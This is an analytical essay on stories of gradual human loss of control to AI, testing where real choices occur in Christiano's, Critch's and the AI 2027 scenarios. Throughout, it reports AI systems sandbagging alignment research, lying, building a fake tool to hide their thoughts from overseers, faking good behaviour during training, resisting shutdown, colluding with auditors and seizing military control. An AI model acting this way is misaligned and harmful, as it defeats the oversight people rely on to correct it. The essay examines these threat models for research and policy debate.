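# Where human choice lies in stories of gradual loss of control to AI

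## What a diffuse failure story is and what would count as a moment of choice

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that people stop being able to steer their future because AI systems, or institutions that run on them, steer it instead. In the better-known kind of story about this, a very capable machine turns on its makers and overpowers everyone else. In a diffuse failure story, humans lose control through many small steps by many actors, with no single decisive event or decision. Companies, officials and ordinary users hand over one task after another, each for a sensible local reason, until the people nominally in charge no longer decide much. No machine rebels, at least at first. Because no single decision causes the loss of control, it is hard to say who could have prevented it, or when.

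Four such accounts have shaped the discussion. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that keeps getting better at pursuing what it can measure and comes to depend on systems that seek influence. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) imagines automated companies that trade with one another and gradually stop serving people. Holden Karnofsky's *How We Could Stumble into AI Catastrophe* (2023) describes developers who patch the problems they can see and carry on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want once they no longer need people to run them.

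These accounts share some vocabulary. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, as profit is for value and reported crime is for safety. It works until someone finds a way to improve the measure without delivering what people want, for instance by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. An AI system is aligned when it is trying to do what its users or owners want, and an institution is aligned when it produces outcomes that people want. Either can be aligned without the other. For example, an assistant may do exactly what a company asks while the company cheats its customers.

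Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, affects who gets to choose. Christiano assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy first. He writes that with a fast enough takeoff, much the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory. A handful of people would then make the choices that a slow takeoff would spread among millions of managers, officials and customers.

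### Sudden events and deliberate decisions

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the two kinds of story their academic names in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

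Kasirzadeh sorts catastrophes by how the harm arrives, which is related to, but different from, whether the story contains a decision. A sudden takeover might strike people who never faced a choice they could have recognised, and a slow decline might include a formal vote. The accumulative hypothesis also ends with a triggering event, which a diffuse failure story doesn't need, since humans could simply matter less and less.

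### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a piece of forecasting fiction, is the most fully worked-out example of a catastrophe that does depend on a decision. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI system that makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas.

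An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment research, as if the undisturbed copies had been holding back. Probes of the system's internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team writes a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

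Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project depends on a system that may be working against it, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and better monitoring.

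Kokotajlo and colleagues then write two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and by mid-2030 the system that replaces that successor has killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee receives the same briefing but votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down.

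### Four questions to ask of any supposed choice

A juncture is a moment when an identifiable person or body chooses between open options, can tell roughly what is at stake, and settles the outcome by choosing. (That is stricter than the "critical juncture" of historians.) The definition breaks into four questions:

1. Who could have chosen?
2. What alternative was open to them?
3. Could they tell what was at stake?
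4. Would a different choice have changed the outcome, with everyone else acting as they did?

An actor for whom the answer to the last question is yes is pivotal.

In *AI 2027* it is easy to say who chose. Ten people voted, and a reader could in principle list them. They also had an open alternative, in the sense that someone had already worked it out. The safety team wanted to shelve Agent-4, bring back the older Agent-3, and have it design a weaker system that humans could understand. This was still an option even though it meant giving up speed. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and its transparent replacement only 20-fold, and the company loses its lead.

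The committee members had no proof, and the probes were known for false alarms, but people with relevant expertise had explicitly warned them of an AI takeover. That is enough to say they could tell roughly what was at stake, since a chooser can know the stakes without knowing whether the warning is correct. But the warning could easily never have come. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that the company would not catch scheming of this kind, in which case there would have been no memo, leak, committee or vote. The moment of choice exists because a monitoring method happened to work and one employee leaked the memo.

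Whether the vote settled the outcome is the hardest question to answer, even in fiction. The two endings are very different, but other people also act differently in each. A month after the vote to slow down, the President uses emergency economic powers to shut down the leading projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. Without that, OpenBrain, having just given up its lead, would have been in a poor position against DeepCent, whose developers suspect their own model is misaligned. So the vote to slow down looks necessary for the better ending but not sufficient.

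The contrast between the endings also cannot serve as an experiment on the vote. In a note to the scenario, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind it, explains that the second ending was harder to write because the team was aiming for a good outcome from a difficult start. The organisation's later variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), places two strong American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain and departs from the slowdown ending over the shutdown of Agent-4. In such a world, a committee that governs one company would settle much less.

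The answer also depends on the size of the actor. The committee as a whole may have been pivotal, but it is doubtful that any one member was. The committee voted 6–4 to continue, so one switched vote would have produced a 5–5 tie, and the scenario has no rule for ties. Two of the six would have had to switch to produce the opposite majority. This problem will be much bigger with thousands of firms than with a committee of ten.

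The race ending also contains a later choice that scores worse. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by his own experts, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he nods. Again, an identifiable person has an alternative. But by then Agent-5, the successor system, is shaping the evidence that reaches the authorities and has built a fake tool that declares its thoughts harmless, so the President can no longer tell what is at stake. Humans could still probably shut the system down in December, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call probably the last month with any plausible chance of human control. They do not, because nothing looks wrong. From the vote onwards the race ending reads much like a diffuse failure story, in which humans grant more permissions each month to an AI adviser everyone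 likes.

In real events, too, a small action can have a large effect without being a moment of choice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when leading American stock indices fell, wiping out almost a trillion dollars of market value, and rebounded within half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the automated selling that followed it. Whoever placed that order could have held it back, but presumably had no idea what it would set off in a market that had spent years moving to high-speed algorithms.

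Chin also points out that the way to intervene against sudden loss of control is to halt the development of dangerous systems. In the gradual case, the danger comes from generally capable AI, which most people want, so much of the work has to happen after development, in how society absorbs it. This means that more people have relevant choices to make, and each of them is less likely to determine the outcome.

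### What it means for humanity to choose

Writers on AI risk often say that humanity gives up control or fails to act in time. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a reason to be wary of treating humanity as a single actor in this way. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An actor in control can also revise its goals, runs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, has enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and keeps the aims of its parts in line with its own. A firm or a state can meet these conditions to varying degrees. Humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority", and nobody has written down its aims or designed a control loop for it. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another, and it can lose control through the combined effect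 of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

So "humanity" does not answer the question of who could have chosen. Collective choice is still possible, though, and Chin and colleagues give an example. They write that humanity sensed the ozone layer thinning, decided to ban the chemicals responsible (chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators), and carried out the ban. According to Chin, scientists proposed the mechanism in 1974, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. Particular governments, rather than any body representing the whole species, spent more than a decade creating the authority to deal with this one problem, and "humanity chose" is reasonable shorthand for what they did. It is poor shorthand for the millions of refrigerator purchases that caused the damage, although humans made those too.

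It also matters which humans have control. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is meant to be the one where humans stay in control. But in the AI Futures Project's summary, the superintelligence is controlled by a few senior people in the company and the government, who can decide what happens to everyone else. Public pressure helped sway the committee in October 2027, but most people in the story had no vote then and have no greater say afterwards.

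### What a story can and cannot show

A detailed story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, with each step following from the one before and nobody acting bizarrely. Anyone who holds that catastrophe requires a malicious machine or a reckless president then has to say which step fails. The AI Futures Project tested the coherence of *AI 2027* a fair amount. The scenario's introduction mentions about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and the writers repeatedly scrapped drafts and started over.

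None of this makes the story likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening, and every added detail lowers it. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe, including his own, is highly unlikely, and he defends only the broad pattern. Chin assigns no probabilities to his pathways. A vivid story makes its low probability easy to forget. Wei Dai, replying under Christiano's post, worried that one memorable story would get stuck in readers' minds as the main or only danger. Planners can partly correct for this by comparing contrasting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents several so that policymakers can test a policy against a range of futures.

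The more serious weakness for the question of choice is that a story contains only the options its author put there. *AI 2027* has two branches, but Kokotajlo and colleagues state that they do not endorse many of the choices in either, and that their actual recommendations will look quite different. They wrote the vote but believed there were better options than either ending shows. The problem is worse in a story with no vote. If no character refuses, calls a meeting or passes a law, that may be because refusing would have been useless, or because the author was explaining something else. Christiano's best-known line on the subject, that there may be no "discrete point" at which consensus recognises that things have gone off the rails, is about recognition, so people could have had real alternatives throughout and never agreed that it was time to use them.

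## Christiano's story of failing proxies and influence-seeking systems

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes futures in which people fail to align their AI systems. Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely future. In the comments on the post, he said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he guessed that the possibility of failure makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that certain and complete failure would make it close to 100% worse. The story has two parts, and people get several chances to act in each.

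### Part I: proxies and their repair

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't show how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which conversation helped. That requires understanding why an approach should work. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps far more with persuading Bob than with informing him. Christiano expects this gap to widen until measurable goals, rather than human intentions, determine where society goes.

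Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that pursuing measurable goals succeeds so easily. In the discussion of his post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he argued that a firm chasing revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one chasing sustainable growth. He thought that chasing a measure helps an organisation only where the people who decide its success look at nothing else. Christiano replied that profit and long-term survival are also easy to measure. This seems right for firms but less clear for governments, and Ngo pointed out that politicians ignore most economists' advice on raising GDP.

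In the story, people build proxies for what they care about, and the proxies gradually diverge from it. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have done good. Police forces create a false sense of security, and legislation comes with ever more convincing accounts of the problems it has solved.

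People notice many of these failures and fix them. Suppose a police department finds that its software lowers reported crime by making reports tedious to file. The department can add a survey of victims, and if the software learns to influence the survey, it can add random audits. Each fix depends on a person understanding how the software got around the last measure. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for that, and the fixes themselves have to be found by trial and error against a target, perhaps a low number of discovered frauds, which is another proxy. By then, millions of systems pursuing simple goals also resist large-scale reform.

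Some states "put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. The whole system is good at appearing prosperous, so the countries that carry on look successful.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

The second part of Christiano's story is about influence-seeking systems, which training might produce by accident. These are AI systems whose behaviour tends to preserve and extend their own influence, whatever task they were given. In the comments, Christiano gave the example of a system that wants there to be paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that scoring well in training will help it get them, so it scores well and training keeps it. A performance test can't easily distinguish such a system from one that simply wants to do the job.

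Christiano said he didn't know how common these systems would be. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so they might already be roughly well-behaved before they are clever enough to fake it. The more recent *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes it as increasingly unlikely that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would create a coherent misaligned system by itself. It locates the remaining danger in large amounts of training on results, in tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. The author had previously given such training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. If that is correct, developers have some control over the danger, since they choose what to train on.

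Testing for good behaviour can backfire, because if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems. These efforts work only while the suppressor can outthink the influence-seeker. Once AI systems outthink people, people have to automate the safeguards too, and the same selection can make those safeguards seek influence.

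For a long time these systems are useful and mostly harmless. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system fights its own shutdown. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, and fixing it would be expensive, so they may do little until a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows people a larger danger. Meanwhile, society loses the ability to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. The influence-seekers now gain more from a breakdown than from cooperating. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a few of them, and the disturbance spreads to the rest.

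Christiano also describes a version without visible disaster, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. They panic and respond strongly, but their response has to go through the same kind of system, and "at that point the game may be up".

Ngo questioned why so many systems would turn against humans at once. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every national leader launching a coup on the same day, which the world might not survive but nobody expects. Wei Dai replied that many military commanders broke away during China's warlord era without any strong agreement between them. Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because the post doesn't specify which systems would have to fail or how well they would have to cooperate.

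Christiano filled in some of this in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He describes two equilibria, or situations that persist because nobody gains by being the only one to change. In one, humans are in control, and each AI system behaves because it expects the others to stop it if it doesn't. In the other, each system revolts because it expects the others to revolt too. A war or a few early defections could tip the world from the first to the second. This explains how AI systems could fail at the same time without agreeing to beforehand, but it assumes that most of the capable ones would already prefer a takeover. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their probability at "tens of percent".

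### Five chances to act

People have at least five chances to act in the story's two parts, though nobody casts a vote like the one in *AI 2027*. Here are the answers, for each chance, to the four questions that define a juncture.

| Chance to act | Who could choose? | Was an alternative open? | Could they tell what was at stake? | Would a different choice have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
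| Repairing a proxy | Managers, regulators, legislators | Yes, while they understand the system | Only the local problem | Locally, but probably not overall |
| Braking | A national government | Yes, at a rising cost | Vaguely | Not for one state alone |
| Responding to a warning shot | Governments and developers | Yes, if the warning comes in time | Yes, if it is clear | Perhaps, if the response is broad |
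| Reducing dependence on automation | Governments, armies, large firms | Yes, but very expensive | Poorly, since the risk is hard to measure | Only through a large joint effort |
| Reacting to an ignored order | The leader who gave it | Hardly any | Yes | Probably not |

None of the five is a clear juncture. People who repair proxies have plenty of power, but they see only a faulty crime statistic or a fraudulent fund. The leader whose troops don't move understands the situation but can do little about it.

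A response to a warning shot comes closest to passing, because people could learn the stakes from a clear warning while they still have power. But the response depends on a warning shot, which nobody chooses, and Christiano gives reasons to think one may not happen.

In the 2019 text, Christiano says that some states brake and fall behind, which implies that no single state could change the outcome by braking alone. He doesn't say what would happen if the leading states braked together, so the text doesn't show that braking is futile, though a reader could easily take it that way.

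The story also has automated systems take over the repair of proxies when it becomes too hard for people, without anyone appearing to decide this. In a real company or ministry, somebody would have to approve the change, and could refuse or keep the older system that people still understood. There would be thousands of such approvals, each probably sensible given the workload, and few of the people signing would think they were giving up the ability to correct mistakes.

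### Whether anyone would see it

Christiano claims there may be no discrete point at which consensus recognises the failure, because of how things look to the people living through it. Ordinary people have a vague sense that something is wrong, but their pushes for reform are poorly aimed. Educated people disagree in good faith because living standards do rise for a while. They can also reasonably ask whether the AI systems' long-term purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

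This is plausible, but people can choose to act without a consensus. Governments often act on matters that divide experts, and a parliament or a company board could act on a minority's warning, as the committee does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. If the claim is right, though, it is unlikely that everyone would recognize the danger at the same time.

*Have we already lost?*, a post from early 2026, asks whether the AI safety community has passed the point of no return. It answers no, but finds it noteworthy that the question feels so unavoidable. Even people who follow AI closely have to argue about whether that point has passed, because no event marks it.

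Recognising the problem might also not be enough. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) lists five ways the world of Part I could become permanent, and only one, genuine ambiguity, is about failing to see the problem. The others are short-term incentives, regulatory capture, dependence on AI together with the loss of human skills, and opposition from the AI systems themselves. Clarke's example of an incentive is a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm treats people unfairly. Dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career, so the chief will quite likely keep it despite knowing what is wrong with it and having an alternative.

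Clarke also compares the story to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made people better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, thought the analogy surprisingly good. It shows how separate leaders can each make sensible purchases and together lose control, though the British were human and had their own army.

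According to the argument about missing warning shots, if people get good at "nipping small failures in the bud", the medium-sized failures that would have alarmed them may never occur. Doing well at the first row of the table therefore makes the situation in the third row less likely to arise.

In his later talk, Christiano adds that training could hide the problem. When an AI system breaks a server, developers will probably give that behaviour a low reward. The system may then learn not to misbehave, or it may learn to misbehave only when no human will be able to come back and give it a low reward. Christiano says it is unclear which of these training would produce. In the second case, each correction stops the visible misbehaviour without removing its cause. The routine decision about whether to train on an incident is therefore more important than it looks, because training may remove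 the developers' evidence of the problem.

But in the same talk, Christiano said that if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence in advance, and that he expects some strange failures outside the laboratory too. He was less confident about how people would react. If a language model threatened to murder a user's family, he said, people would not give up on language models. So one can expect warnings and still doubt that they will lead people to change course.

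### When reversal stops being possible

In Part I, people lose their last chance to change course when they no longer understand enough to tell which change would help, though they may still own the factories and be physically able to switch them off. In Part II, they lose it when AI systems could keep control against people who know exactly what is happening and want it back. These two times need not coincide, and between them there could be a period in which humans have the power to stop but can't find out whether they should.

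Christiano doesn't seem to think the loss of understanding is permanent on its own. A commenter on *What failure looks like* quotes a later remark of his that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. This makes sense, because confused people who still held real power could halt everything and spend ten years studying it, unless something could prevent them.

Carl Shulman, who has long worked on risks from AI, objected in the same comments that Christiano's wording hides this. He thought it leads readers to imagine that no robot armies seize the world, when in fact AI systems end up with military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. He cited a Vox article that had summarised the first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction.

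Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still considered the ignored order basically accurate, but he didn't want to make the armies central. He expected failure to come before machines could defeat everyone at once, because humans are divided and there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. He also thought that stressing the armies would make unity and stability look like a solution, when he considers them a stopgap.

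Shulman's objection gives an outer limit on human choice, since it no longer matters whether people agree, understand or vote once AI systems control the means of force. Christiano's reply implies that the practical limit comes earlier, before any military action. He wrote that by the time robot armies are killing people, a reasonable person would blame the earlier point where everything got out of control.

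The exchange also makes the story less gradual. Christiano admitted that Part I is misleading about time. He said it describes "the last moments where we could have actually done something", which could be quite brief to an onlooker, with the takeover perhaps a year after things go off the rails. Shulman thought the in-between state wouldn't last in any case. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

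In his comments on Clarke, Shah guessed that AI systems will be replacing individual humans while failure is still preventable. By the time they replace entire institutions, he thought, people will probably be well past the point where they could do anything about the future. This guess offers a way to date the last chance to prevent failure, and people could check it as things happen.

### The 2021 story and later changes

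Christiano posted a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), after Critch published a similar one. "Outer" alignment is about whether developers train for the right goal. Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each. This makes the story a good test of whether diligent repair would be enough.

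In Christiano's story, AI systems design factories, choose investments and plan wars, and people judge them by results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can fake the messages coming out of it. People fix these problems with penalties for fraud discovered later, better audits, satellites and hundreds of extra cameras, and afterwards nobody reports any trouble.

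Partway through the story, people are frightened and still understand enough to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. The United States can't do this alone without accepting military irrelevance, and its own AI systems produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. This is the closest any of Christiano's versions comes to a juncture, because two governments could choose to stop and know roughly what they are afraid of. Stopping together would probably have changed the outcome, but neither government is pivotal by itself.

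They carry on, and next they lose the ability to understand what is happening. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on it. Later nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Ordinary automated auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be sceptical always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way humans would follow. In the end machines corrupt the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The experts aren't surprised. No sudden event took place that they could have avoided by knowing about it beforehand, because better sensors required slow human insight, which had fallen hopelessly behind.

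The story depends heavily on speed. Christiano guessed that the change from a "kind of weird" world to explosive growth would take between 3 and 30 years, and he centred the story on 3. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He was also a bit sceptical that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the story.

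The talk focuses more on what happens before any failure. Christiano says that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually disempower humanity, but people don't give them that ability until there is good reason to think they wouldn't use it. On this view, the important choice is when to deploy AI so widely that humans have to trust it, although many companies and governments would be making that choice at once.

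He has revised the picture but hasn't abandoned it. About two years after the original post, in his exchange with Ngo, he said his views had changed "considerably in the details". He now thought that going out with a whimper might turn into something abrupt, unless people were too disorganised to put up a fight. He considered that fairly likely if there is a catastrophe at all. He also called it an error to have left out what happens after the singularity, his term for the period of explosive growth. He had skipped it because the high-stakes decisions are over by then.

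Ngo asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment in the meantime and replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might run out of time, because massive investment in the problem may not arrive until 5 to 10 years before the singularity. He thought that even a billion dollars a year could go largely to irrelevant work, and that by the time people tried to replace the systems they had deployed, they might no longer be able to.

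## Critch's production web and whether one company could refuse

In Christiano's first story, a country that puts on the brakes alone falls behind the countries that carry on. Andrew Critch wrote a scenario in which the same thing happens to companies. Critch has been an algorithmic stock trader and a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and one of his interests is how to mitigate races between companies and between nations. In March 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories that all end in human extinction. ("Multipolar" means that several powerful actors have advanced AI, rather than just one.)

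### How the production web grows

The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. The software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and even settle some conflicts, so they can automate almost all of their own work.

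Companies in nearly every industry adopt the software, some even for the chief executive's job. Companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind, which pressures the others to automate further.

The most automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, so they increasingly trade with one another. They supply materials, property, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers join them whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies, which Critch calls the production web, can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

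Each company is loosely trying to maximise production in its sector, but its real objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom to yield productive business practices. People get plenty of cheap goods. The companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Board members worry, but they can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard. Under that standard, the test is whether consumers are worse off, for instance through higher prices, and these consumers are getting more goods for less money.

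Everyone eventually recognises the danger, which Christiano thought might never happen. But by then the factories are everywhere, well defended, and necessary for people's basic needs. This is lock-in, where earlier investments and dependence make changing course very hard or impossible. The companies no longer have to keep people content, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy what humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

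### The walk to the restaurant

Critch attributes this to a robust agent-agnostic process, which reaches the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she makes her way back to them. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who pay more attention to the route, can swap places with the people at the back, and the group still arrives at the same restaurant.

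A process like this needs a control loop, which corrects departures from the path as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. For the walkers, this is presumably the wish to eat together. In the production web it is competition, because a company that automates less than its rivals loses business until it catches up or shrinks. Critch argues that someone who knows about the control loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which company will replace whom. He doesn't want readers to think of the process as an agent with wishes of its own.

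Critch gives two explanations of the catastrophe and accepts both. One is that many agents each played a significant part, but none was primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually removed humans from control and later drove them extinct. A possible remedy for the first problem is to give every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside. For the second, it is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks we arguably need both remedies, and he says more work is needed to establish what level of pressure is tolerable.

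The restaurant example leaves room for refusal. The distracted walker comes back because she still wants to have dinner with the others. If she would rather go home, she can, and they will eat without her. So whether a company that refuses to automate would survive and whether its refusal would make any difference to everyone else are separate questions.

### Different versions with the same ending

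Critch calls the story above version 1a and rewrites it to show how little the details matter. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant. Engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and the management software comes later, from a company inside the production web.

In version 1c, human institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then either relax their own rules or "fall behind in significance". Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, and the governments find that they could shut it down only by fighting a civil war against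 the companies and everyone who depends on them.

A faster version, 1d, takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for building automated organisations that broker business deals. There are five of these organisations by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150, they have arrangements with almost every major company. They build free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pushing for regulation. Well-connected executives and some government agencies notice, but the organisations arrange to build well-defended facilities before anyone can organise against them.

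Critch chose the outcome of each version, so comparing them can't test his claims as an experiment would. He could have written a version in which the boards panic early and everyone lives. He says that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, so long as they eventually do. The story therefore assumes their failure, so version 1c can't be evidence for it.

The change from 1a to 1b tests whether it matters who automates first, but not whether a company can refuse, because no company in 1b tries to. The strict countries in 1c come closest to refusing, but Critch doesn't say how large they are or whether they act together. He also never removes the competitive pressure. If competition is the cause, the story should end well when competition is weak enough, and a version where it does would have helped readers see how weak that is.

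One commenter on the post was also unconvinced, because he thought the scenarios assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. But big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product, so a company that refuses has more time than Critch allows. The commenter still expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

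Critch also tells two war stories in which the choice of agent seems to matter more than he suggests. In both, two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and a malfunction kills everyone. The systems in the first story retaliate automatically. In the second, people monitor the output under public instructions to respond to any perceived attack with total annihilation, so everyone dies only if they obey. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged an alarm about incoming American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. A more obedient officer might have done otherwise, so in at least some processes it matters a great deal who carries out a step.

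The rewrites are still a useful reply to someone who thinks that modern banks or better reporting rules would solve the problem, because 1c describes how companies might get around both. They give a reason to be suspicious of any remedy that fixes just one step, though they don't show that the companies would succeed.

### Why the chief executive doesn't warn the board

In the comments under the post, Critch and Christiano argue at length about whether the story makes sense. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had objected that the AI systems in the story are not aligned with their owners, so it doesn't show a new kind of problem. Christiano had the same impression and asked Critch to go through the decisions one at a time.

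He pointed out that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as possible. But it would do this for its shareholders, so he asked at what point it would start using its resources against them. He also asked why, if the chief executive were an aligned AI system, it wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. And if oxygen were running out, he asked, why wouldn't the company put as much effort into securing oxygen as it had put into building factories?

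Critch replied with a part of the story that isn't in the post. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors' input keeps it close to what they want. Then the directors see that these meetings are slow and make the company uncompetitive, so they tell the system to do more and more without them. The system might warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. They answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their chief executives manage to agree.

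Christiano did not accept that such a system is aligned. He said that a system that keeps him happy with each decision while drifting further from what he really wants is a paradigm example of misalignment, as is one that takes his property and gives it back only if he checks every day. He thought the scenario was dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned, and that the obvious improvement was for those systems to actually benefit their shareholders.

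Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Christiano treats it as a yes-or-no description, while Critch treats it as a matter of degree and worries about counting nearly aligned systems as fully aligned. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is not. The result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. A system that keeps 99.99% of what people care about at each step could therefore lose almost everything over enough steps. But this calculation assumes that nobody ever reverses the losses, and the check-ins are meant to reverse them.

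Another commenter noticed that a lot depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a single team can do one properly in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and the board is giving up control it could have kept. If a check-in takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The board would also have much less choice, because the directors could keep meeting without learning what they needed to know. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems become more capable, whereas Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still be too slow for the market.

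Critch's reply explains that a warning might not help because the board can overrule the system. His explanation of why the system gives no further warnings is weaker. He says the chief executive no longer checks in often enough to have these conversations, but a system that negotiates thousands of deals could presumably message the directors when it expects the company to contribute to their deaths. A third commenter asked why several such systems wouldn't independently bring their boards a plan for cooperation and then start negotiating with the other companies. This seems natural if the systems are as well aligned as Critch supposes.

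Critch also doesn't really explain why the shareholders get nothing back, which Christiano called the main mystery of the story. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned". He thought the web as a whole could be misaligned with human culture while each part was aligned well enough for the people dealing with it to let it continue. On this account, the problem is that many people separately decide to set too low a standard for letting the parts continue.

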